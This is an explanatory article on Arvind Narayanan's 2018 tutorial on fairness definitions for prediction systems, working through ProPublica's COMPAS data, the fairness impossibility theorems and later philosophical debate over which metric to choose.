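# Narayanan's "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics": Fairness Metrics as Value Choices

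## The tutorial and the definitions it compared

*21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018) is a tutorial by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, on the many mathematical definitions of fairness that researchers have proposed for prediction systems. It deals with classifiers, which are programs that sort people or things into classes, such as loan applicants who are likely to repay and those who are likely to default. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to guide decisions about people. Most of the definitions use a fairness metric, a number computed from a system's predictions and the real outcomes that is compared between groups, such as black and white defendants. Narayanan argued that every definition reflects a view about what matters morally, that no technical result can show which view is right, and that researchers should welcome having many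 definitions.

Narayanan gave the tutorial on 23 February 2018 in New York, at the first conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAT*), now called FAccT. Benthall (2018), in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, explains the asterisk as a wildcard, signalling a broader scope than earlier workshops such as FAT/ML, on machine learning. FAccT's programme lists the hour-long tutorial under "Translating to Social Science", so he was explaining computer science to people outside the field. In a parallel session, speakers from the Legal Aid Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group explained pre-trial detention to computer scientists.

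Narayanan came to fairness from privacy research. A speaker profile from the computing systems association USENIX describes his work on online tracking and cryptocurrencies, and his doctoral thesis on why removing names from data doesn't make people anonymous. According to Princeton University's *Bio*, his work was among the first to show that machine learning reflects cultural stereotypes, and he now directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

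In the published abstract, Narayanan stated two goals. The first was to explain the definitions and make explicit the values in each, so that policymakers could see what was at stake and computer scientists would stop looking for the one true definition. He wrote that the proliferation of definitions "is to be celebrated, not shunned". The second was to bring technical findings to ethicists, philosophers and experts in the fields where institutions use these systems. He compared many of these findings to trolley problems, thought experiments in which every available choice harms someone.

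Carlos Castillo assigns the 55-minute recording in a university course. A listener's summary, *TL;DS*, ends with a list of about sixteen definitions from the talk, or more if the several diversity formulas are counted separately. According to the summary, Narayanan says there are so many because different applications call for different measures, different people have different stakes in the same decision, and any definition broad enough to cover every case would be empty.

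### The dispute over COMPAS

For the definitions that compare groups, Narayanan drew on a public dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk-scoring program that Northpointe, now equivant, sells to criminal justice agencies. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the program scores them from 1 to 10 on several risks, including recidivism, or a return to crime. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

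In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters counted any new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They also merged the "medium" scores (5 to 7) and the "high" ones (8 to 10) into one higher-risk class, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners said that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. Their central finding was that, among people with no new arrest, black defendants had received a higher-risk score nearly twice as often as white defendants.

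Northpointe rejected the conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignore the two groups' different recidivism rates, and that the correct statistics showed the scores were equally accurate for both races. Northpointe also dismissed the mistakes that troubled the reporters as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica quoted those words in its reply and stood by its findings.

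### The definitions worked on one table

Neither side disputed the counts. ProPublica's figures for the two groups are these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Every group measure in the dispute is a ratio computed from these numbers. "Flagged" below means the defendant had a higher-risk score.

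| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Definition that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% | none |
| Share flagged | 2,174 of 3,696 = 59% | 854 of 2,454 = 35% | statistical parity |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% | error rate balance |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% | error rate balance |
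| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% | predictive parity |
| Accuracy | 2,359 of 3,696 = 64% | 1,644 of 2,454 = 67% | equal accuracy |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here a new arrest within two years. It reflects the behavior of the defendants and the police who arrest them, and would be the same if COMPAS did not exist. All the other rows in the table depend on the tool.

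A judge using risk scores will care most about the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who turn out to have the outcome. The judge knows the score but not what the defendant will do, and so needs to know how far to trust the label. Predictive parity holds when this value is the same in every group, which is appealing because a high-risk label then means the same thing for each group. COMPAS comes close, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and Northpointe defended it on this basis. The judge also needs to know how far to trust a low score. Among defendants with low scores, 65% of black defendants and 71% of white defendants had no new arrest, so a low score was slightly more reliable for white defendants.

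A defendant who will not commit another crime wants to know the chance of being labeled high risk anyway. This is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged as high risk. It was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Comparing these rates reflects an old principle of criminal law, that the innocent should not suffer for what others do, and in particular that innocent people of one race should not suffer this more than innocent people of another. The disparity remained when the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, instead of merging medium and high scores. Under that stricter cutoff, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

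The false negative rate measures the opposite mistake, the share of people with the outcome who were wrongly labelled low risk. It was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Future victims have the most obvious interest in keeping it low. The gap also raises a question of equal leniency, since white defendants who were later rearrested were more likely to have received a low score than black defendants who were. Error rate balance requires both error rates to be equal across groups, and in COMPAS neither is. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in their catalogue of these definitions, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, link error rate balance to the viewpoint of the people being judged, because it groups them by what they actually did rather than by what the program predicted.

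The two camps were often counting the same people but dividing by different totals. For example, 805 black defendants had a higher-risk score and no new arrest. They were 45% of all black defendants with no new arrest, and the equivalent figure for white defendants was 23%. They were also 37% of all black defendants with a higher-risk score, and the equivalent figure for white defendants was 41%. The tool therefore looks much harsher on black defendants by the first measure and slightly harsher on white defendants by the second. Both calculations are correct, and arithmetic alone can't determine which denominator to use.

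Someone concerned with the whole society may care less about errors than about who ends up in jail. *TL;DS* presents this third viewpoint as the question of whether the selected group is demographically balanced. Statistical parity requires the tool to flag the same share of every group, whatever the outcomes. In Broward County it flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white ones. To close the gap, it would have had to flag about 890 fewer black defendants or about 590 more white ones. Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons for requiring parity. The records of outcomes may be unreliable, which would make error rates computed from them unreliable too. Or the records may be accurate, but the difference they show may result from injustice, which a fair institution should not pass on.

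A county official buying software would probably ask first about accuracy, the share of all predictions that came true. Accuracy was nearly equal for black and white defendants, at 64% and 67%, and Northpointe emphasized this. But accuracy gives a needless detention and a missed crime equal weight, so it can hide differences in the kind of mistake. False alarms made up 60% of the 1,337 wrong predictions about black defendants and 43% of the 810 about white defendants. Treatment equality, a definition Mitchell and colleagues list, captures this difference by comparing the ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. There were about two missed rearrests for every three false alarms among black defendants, and about four for every three among white defendants.

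So the same tool nearly passes on predictive parity and accuracy but fails badly on error rate balance and statistical parity. A few months after the tutorial, Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied the leading definitions to a single case of their own and also found it fair by some and unfair by others. A better tool would not by itself remove the conflict, because no imperfect tool can equalise the positive predictive value and both error rates at once when base rates differ.

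### Definitions the table cannot show

The table has only two classes, but COMPAS gives ten scores. Calibration within groups extends predictive parity to scores. It requires that, in every group, a fraction z of the people given a risk score of z have the outcome. If a program assigns a 30% risk to a set of black defendants and a set of white defendants, it is calibrated at that score if 30% of each set are rearrested. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not percentages, so the practical test is whether each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups.

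Mitchell and colleagues report that COMPAS meets this standard, but ProPublica concluded from its own analysis that the score worked differently for black and white defendants. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, while the ratio for black defendants was only 2.99. This evidence is thin, because the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and ProPublica found no such difference in the separate score for violent crime.

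A calibrated score can still be terrible. Suppose a program ignored everything about the defendants except race, and gave every black defendant in the table a risk of 51% and every white defendant a risk of 39%. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated within both groups, but a judge who detained everyone above 50% would jail every black defendant and release every white one. Narayanan later co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), which warns that meeting any one of the basic statistical criteria still "permits blatantly unfair solutions".

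Blindness is the simplest definition, and many people's first thought. It requires that race not be an input to the program, and the value behind it is that an institution should not sort people by race at all. A University of Toronto course page points out that race was not among COMPAS's inputs, yet its error rates still differed by race. *TL;DS* gives Narayanan's explanation, which is that such a pattern can arise without prejudice. It is a side effect of maximising accuracy, and learning programs are very good at finding proxies, other facts about a person that go along with race. A long questionnaire about someone's life and record contains plenty of them. ProPublica's reporters found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record, though Northpointe called the reporters' statistical models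 misspecified.

Blindness to gender can also make a risk rating less accurate. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with only 48% of women given that rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge there who read "high risk" the same way for everyone would have overestimated the danger from women.

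Individual fairness ignores groups and requires a system to treat people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. In its basic form, this means using one cutoff for everybody. ProPublica's reading of COMPAS meets this requirement, since it counted a score of 5 as higher risk for any defendant. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more demanding form. Someone must first supply a similarity metric, which measures how different any two people are for the purpose of the decision. The system may then treat two people differently only to the extent that they differ on that metric.

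Any fixed cutoff breaks the rule, a surprising consequence that Narayanan put to the audience as a provocation. A defendant who just reaches a 5 and one who just misses it may be almost identical, yet the first is certain to be flagged and the second is certain not to be. Only a program with some randomness, which gives the two nearly equal chances of being flagged, can satisfy the definition, and a defendant might not accept a lottery as fair. Choosing the similarity metric is harder still, because all the moral disagreement becomes disagreement about who counts as similar. People may disagree, for example, about whether a man with two old convictions is more like a man with none or a man with two recent ones. Dwork's group wanted the metric to be public and open to revision. According to *TL;DS*, Narayanan thought practice was far from this, since companies have more to gain from secrecy.

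He also covered definitions that do not concern the results of a decision. Process fairness concerns the inputs. Researchers survey people on whether it is fair to use a given fact, such as a parent's arrest, and score the fact by the share who say yes. Other definitions deal with what Narayanan, following the scholar Kate Crawford, called representational harms, in which a system reinforces a demeaning picture of a group without denying anyone a job or a loan. For example, if an image search for an occupation returns mostly men, one can measure whether the results match the real workforce or exaggerate the imbalance. Narayanan said the technology industry tends to regard a match as correct and unbiased, and he left open whether a system should mirror a stereotype even when the numbers are accurate.

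### The data behind the table

ProPublica's table has become a standard teaching example. The lecture notes for Harvard's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still print its error rates. The table contains a mistake that went largely unnoticed for three years.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The arrest records ran to 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these defendants if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. This added 998 recidivists to the data and raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

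Correcting the mistake changes some measures more than others. The false positive rate stays the same, because it is computed only from people with no new arrest, and the mistake affected none of them. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the extra recidivists had low and higher-risk scores in almost the same proportions as the rest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The base rates fall to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. This slightly weakens the defence by Northpointe, which had used the same faulty data. The gap in predictive value grows from about four percentage points to six, and the gap in accuracy roughly doubles, to 62% against 69%.

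The other problem, which no recount can fix, is that the table measures rearrest rather than reoffending. Some people reoffend and are never caught, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. If officers watch black neighbourhoods more closely, a black defendant who reoffends is more likely to appear in the table as a recidivist than a white defendant who reoffends, and some of the 349 white "false positives" may be people who reoffended but were not caught. According to a second listener's notes, also titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, Narayanan said the COMPAS scores were not biased in the statistician's sense, meaning that they were neither too high nor too low on average, but added that this was true only with respect to rearrest.

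The choice between definitions depends partly on why base rates differ. Narayanan gave three possible reasons: faulty measurement, the effects of past injustice such as a cycle of poverty and crime, and a real difference between the groups that comes from neither. A dataset does not show how much each contributes. *TL;DS* describes one response, in which some people repair the data and others make sure that the program adds no bias of its own. The counterargument is that in criminal justice nobody has the information needed to repair arrest records. On that view, the reasonable course is to assume that the groups do not inherently differ and to require statistical parity. COMPAS does very badly by that definition, since it flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants.

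## What the impossibility theorems prove

Predictive parity and error rate balance also conflict in tools other than COMPAS. In the autumn of 2016, researchers proved that almost no tool can satisfy both when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for tools that either flag a person or do not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give scores. According to Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that these could not all hold at once.

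### Chouldechova's equation

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. The tool misses some of those with the outcome, at the false negative rate (FNR), and correctly flags the other pN × (1 − FNR). The positive predictive value (PPV) then fixes the number of false alarms. If it is 75%, for example, there is one false alarm for every three correct flags, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the total number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR), and N cancels:

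FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is arithmetic on the four cells of a table like ProPublica's, so it holds however the tool works. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of the outcome, is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have the higher false positive rate.

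In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value (63%) and false negative rate (28%) for white defendants as for black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants.

Conversely, equal error rates can produce unequal predictive values. Suppose a new tool had a 30% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate in both groups. Among 1,000 black defendants, 514 would have a new arrest. The tool would flag 360 of them, plus 146 people with no new arrest, for a positive predictive value of 71%. Among 1,000 white defendants, it would correctly flag 276 and wrongly flag 182, for a predictive value of 60%. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, the same error rates give a wider gap, with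 predictive values of 64% and 50%.

Matsui Smola and Smola describe two exceptions, though neither is much help to a court. A tool can meet all three requirements if it never raises a false alarm, even if it misses many people, or if it flags people but is always wrong.

A designer therefore has to give up one of the three equalities, and Chouldechova works through the options. If the false negative rates may differ, the tool can keep the other two measures equal, but COMPAS would have to fail to flag about 70% of the black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. If the false positive rates may differ, the burden falls on people who have no new arrest. Suppose every flagged defendant gets a sentence one year longer. With COMPAS's actual error rates, black defendants with no new arrest would then serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants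 with no new arrest.

Her third option is to let the predictive values differ, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. A court could do this by setting a different cutoff for each race. It could then treat two people with the same score differently, which violates individual fairness in its basic form.

### The theorem about risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues consider tools that give each person a probability score, and they set three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The second is that people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do not have it. The last two extend error rate balance from flags to scores.

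The proof is short. Suppose 100 black defendants each have a score of 30%. If the score is calibrated, 30 of them will have a new arrest, which is also the sum of their scores. The same is true at every other score, so the average score of the whole group must equal its base rate, p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's average is a mixture of the two:

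(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranged, this is x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If y is 70%, for example, x must be about 32% for black defendants and 19% for white defendants. If the base rates differ, the two groups can share the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, so that everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though this would be useless to a judge.

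COMPAS illustrates the theorem if we convert its two labels into calibrated percentages. A higher-risk label becomes 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and a low-risk label becomes 35% and 29%. Although these percentages are accurate for each group, black defendants have a higher average score than white defendants, both among people with no new arrest (48% versus 36%) and among people with one (55% versus 45%).

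Calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it covers low scores as well as high ones. A tool with no false alarms can therefore be an exception to Chouldechova's result but not to the one for calibration. In the group with the higher base rate, a larger share of the people labeled low-risk would later be arrested.

Statistical parity doesn't resolve the conflict either. A calibrated score has a different average in each group whenever base rates differ, so it violates the version of parity that compares average scores. The imaginary tool with equal error rates of 30% would also violate parity, because it would flag 51% of black defendants and 46% of white ones. To flag equal shares of each group while keeping its error rates equal, a tool would have to flag people with and without the outcome equally often, so its flags would carry no information about the outcome.

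The theorems apply to human decisions as well as to software. The decisions of a judge who sets bail by instinct also fill a table with four cells, and Chouldechova's equation applies to it. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about scores, whether they come from an algorithm or from "a system of human decision-makers". In their medical example, more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. Unless the test is perfect, its estimates will be skewed for at least one sex, or healthy people of one sex will get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex will get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. So replacing COMPAS with unaided judges might change the size of the disparities, but it would not remove the conflict between fairness criteria.

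### How large the conflict is

Exact equality is a severe standard, and no county would reject a tool because two error rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version, their Theorem 1.2. Let each of the three conditions fail by a small proportion, ε. Then either the two base rates lie within f(ε) of each other, or prediction is nearly perfect, in the sense that people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The proof gives the function explicitly:

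f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

Because of the square root, f(ε) is much larger than ε when ε is small. A tolerance of 1% allows base rates to differ by about 10 percentage points, and a tolerance of 5% allows about 32. The gap in Broward County was 12 points, so the theorem would impose no constraint there at a 5% tolerance, but at 1% it would require near-perfect prediction, with an average score of about 90% for people with a new arrest.

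Chouldechova had already found that letting the predictive value for black defendants differ from the white group's 59% by up to 5 points allowed a large range of possible error rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched systematically in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and used a program to count the combinations for which the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value were equal in two groups, within a given tolerance. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. A tolerance of 5 points generally allowed solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

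They then used real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects to test 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, an optimising program searched for a set of people to select that would nearly satisfy all three criteria, with 30% of the selections being mistakes. It failed for only three combinations. One was a Ukrainian exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The program succeeded on American commuting times by race, where the gap was slightly larger but the base rates were closer to 50%.

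This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The program selected people using their actual outcomes, which no court or bank can know when it makes a decision. It showed that fair selections existed, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make them.

The findings do not contradict Theorem 1.2. Bell and colleagues describe it as allowing approximate fairness only if base rates or predictions are within ε of the ideal, but the theorem's actual limit is f(ε), and gaps of 10 or 20 points fall well inside the 32 that a 5% tolerance allows. The two papers also test different things. Bell and colleagues require nearly equal predictive values for the people a tool flags, but nothing about the people it doesn't flag. An invented tool with Broward County's base rates shows why this matters:

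| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 45% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 66% |
| New arrests among people with a low-risk label | 39% | 25% |

This tool meets all three criteria within a tolerance of 5 points and is slightly more accurate than COMPAS. But among people labeled low-risk, the two groups' recidivism rates now differ by 14 points, compared with 6 for COMPAS. Much of the conflict has moved to this difference, which the three criteria don't measure.

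Full calibration rules out that escape. Matsui Smola and Smola derive an equation for how much imbalance must remain. For a calibrated score, the gap in base rates, multiplied by x + (1 − y), equals a weighted average of the two gaps in average scores. The term x + (1 − y) measures how far the score is from perfect, with 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a useless one. In Broward County, keeping both gaps within 5 points would require people with a new arrest to score almost 60 points higher, on average, than people without one. When its labels are converted to percentages, COMPAS separates them by only 8 or 9 points. The conflict is large for a predictor this weak, even though Theorem 1.2 would allow a 5% tolerance.

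Better prediction reduces the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a score's miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between them add up, with suitable weights, to a fixed total. This total, which they call the "total unfairness budget", is the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. In ProPublica's table, black defendants make up 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without. Halving the squared error would halve the budget. The result assumes that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. It also lets a gap against one group cancel a gap against the other, so the total can be small even when both gaps are large.

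Elzayn and Goldin also applied standard methods for correcting unfairness to the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they often increased total unfairness because they made the predictions less accurate.

### What the theorems take as given

None of these proofs depends on why the base rate differs between groups. This matters when the outcome is rearrest rather than reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If black and white defendants reoffended equally often but police caught them at different rates, a tool could in principle satisfy every condition for reoffending and still fail on the arrest records. The theorem would still hold for those records, but the conflict would result from the difference in policing.

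The proofs also hold the base rate fixed, although a decision rule can change how people behave. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that error rate balance and predictive parity can hold together when people respond to the rule, even if the groups face quite different circumstances. This is an existence result, and whether defendants respond to a risk score in the required way is an empirical question.

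The theorems also assume that the outcome is a yes or a no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a counterexample for outcomes that vary by degree. Suppose a tool can identify only whether a person's result will fall in the upper or lower half of a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly. If the groups differ only in the share of their members in each half, the predictions are calibrated for both groups, and people with the same result always get the same prediction. The tool then meets all three fairness conditions, though it is imperfect and the groups' averages differ. Such cases require special circumstances, and Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the impossibility still holds.

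The theorems also do not establish which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that they are not recommending how to handle the conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that even with equal base rates, no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair. If the data for two groups differ in any way, a system can pass every test on the list and fail another that is not on it.

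## Whether choosing a metric is a value judgement

If mathematics cannot tell a designer which condition to drop, something else has to. For Narayanan, that something is values. His argument comes down to four claims:

1. The criteria conflict, so no designer can satisfy them all.
2. Each criterion expresses a defensible claim about what people are owed.
3. Neither data nor mathematics ranks these claims.
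4. Whoever picks a metric therefore ranks them by values, knowingly or not.

Choosing a metric would be a value judgement even if a tool could satisfy every criterion at once, because someone would still have to decide which equalities were worth checking. A county could require flagged defendants to have the same average height in both groups, but nobody asks for this, because height has nothing to do with fairness. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define a criterion called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration and, unlike calibration, is compatible with error rate balance outside trivial cases. They prove this compatibility, but people still have to judge whether Spanning is relevant to fairness. When criteria conflict, choosing one also means giving up another.

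Calling the choice of metric a value judgement does not make it arbitrary. People give reasons for their moral views, and facts bear on those reasons. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose setting out the reasons in two steps. A designer first defends a conception of fairness for the setting, such as equality before the law in a court or equitable access to care in a hospital, and then defends a metric as a measure of that conception. This lets a critic identify where the reasoning fails.

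### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden disputes the idea that each criterion expresses something people are owed. He imagines a population in which each person is randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Each coin has an accurate label giving its chance of landing heads. A program predicts whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, reports that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 50%. Hedden considers this program perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact, and because no other program could be expected to do as well.

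In his worked case, room A contains 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B contains 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are these:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
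| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Accuracy | 16 of 20 = 80% | 12 of 20 = 60% |

The program violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden examines. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a 75% coin lands heads 75% of the time in either room. The violations occur because room A has clear cases and room B has borderline ones, and any predictor makes more mistakes about borderline cases. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, since both rooms have the same base rate.

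If the program is fair, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fair prediction. The unequal error rates ProPublica found would then not be enough to show that COMPAS was unfair. This would help Northpointe only partly, because it defended COMPAS by appealing to predictive parity, which is also one of the ten. Much of the conflict in the theorems would no longer be between rival kinds of fairness.

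Hedden's argument concerns only predictions, and he allows that the decisions people base on them may still be unfair. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, such as a program using race or a proxy for it. He finds calibration compelling as a requirement, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups, but he doesn't prove that it is necessary.

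### The replies

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had already taken a different view of which measures matter in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which also differed by race in Broward County. A court has to decide how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and its answer should be the same for both races.

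An unequal ratio doesn't prove that a court has weighed the errors differently, because the ratio also depends on base rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains. Hellman therefore treats a difference as a reason for suspicion, since the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. She and Hedden agree that unequal errors are not unfair in themselves, but they disagree about calibration. He thinks fairness may require it, while she thinks it concerns a different question.

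Her remedy is better prediction, even if that requires the program to use race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, and a program without data on race can't account for that difference.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's program is fair but deny that COMPAS resembles it. One can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can release the same defendant that often, so the developers of COMPAS had to estimate risk from the behaviour of other defendants. Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record, and the other charges the driver for the accidents of other people of similar age and sex.

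They argue that because people have a claim to be treated as individuals, this kind of prediction is wrong unless something outweighs that claim. Preventing serious harm might, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which could require equal error rates.

This reply establishes only a possibility, since Viganò and colleagues do not identify a metric that COMPAS must satisfy. Hedden also has a version of his argument without coins, in which any calibrated program predicts reoffending and the people it scores are randomly assigned to two rooms. The program may fail the same ten criteria, yet it treats nobody worse because of their room. This version works even if the program learned from other people's records.

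A better reply is that racial groups differ from groups of people sorted at random into two rooms. Lazar and Stone, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable cost to everyone else. Their reasons depend on a history of injustice, which the randomly sorted groups do not have.

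Calibration has critics too. According to the encyclopedia, Hu argues that a score calibrated for black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate, so it does not mean the same thing for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring.

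Hedden's example weakens Narayanan's argument by showing that a criterion can seem necessary for fairness when it isn't, at least for predictions alone. But the example also relies on the moral judgements that the coin program is fair and that unfairness means treating individuals worse because of their group. Once a county uses the scores to jail people, a false alarm also harms the person jailed, and someone has to decide whether it matters that one group suffers more false alarms.

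### Metrics as targets

A metric that is useful as a warning may still do harm as a target. In 2018 the Stanford researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made this case against the most popular definitions of fairness. The abstract of *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a 2018 ICML tutorial, warns of "serious adverse consequences" when designers use such definitions as objectives. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets out the details.

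Their main objection to equal error rates is the problem in Hedden's rooms, which they call infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how risk is spread through a group, including among people far from the cutoff. Suppose a court detained everyone whose coin was more likely than not to land heads, and then had to equalise the false positive rates. It could detain about one more person from room A, whose risk was only 12.5%, or release two or three people from room B with a risk of 60%. Either way it would treat people with the same risk differently, and both groups could end up worse off.

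Ignoring a protected attribute such as sex can also backfire, as it did when Broward County used one test for men and women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for each to avoid overestimating women's risk.

Calibration does not prevent deliberate discrimination either, and even a score based only on race can satisfy it. A bank that wanted to avoid minority borrowers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If default rates within each neighbourhood were the same for every race, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy people from poor areas.

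Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everyone. They accept exceptions, for instance where a bank's lending could improve the long-run distribution of wealth. To limit the bias in arrest records, they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where the bias is probably smaller.

This is a good argument against enforcing equal error rates automatically, but it still relies on value judgements. Treating equally risky people alike is a form of individual fairness, with risk as the measure of similarity. The cutoff is also a moral choice. On the simplest accounting, a court that detains people above a 50% risk treats a needless detention and a missed crime as equally bad. With a cutoff of 80%, it treats a needless detention as four times as bad as a missed crime.

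Using a single cutoff also assumes that mistakes harm everyone equally. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Robert Long, who argues that fairness may require a different cutoff for each group if bail set too high does more damage to people who are already poor. Long could agree with Corbett-Davies and Goel on every defendant's risk and still disagree with them about whom to release.

### Deriving a metric from principles

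Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, tried to make the choice of metric systematic with a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. A user answers a series of questions to arrive at a definition. Some of the questions are largely factual, such as whether reliable records of the outcome exist. Others are moral or political, such as whether the organisation has a policy of helping a disadvantaged group, or whether a difference in base rates should count as legitimate.

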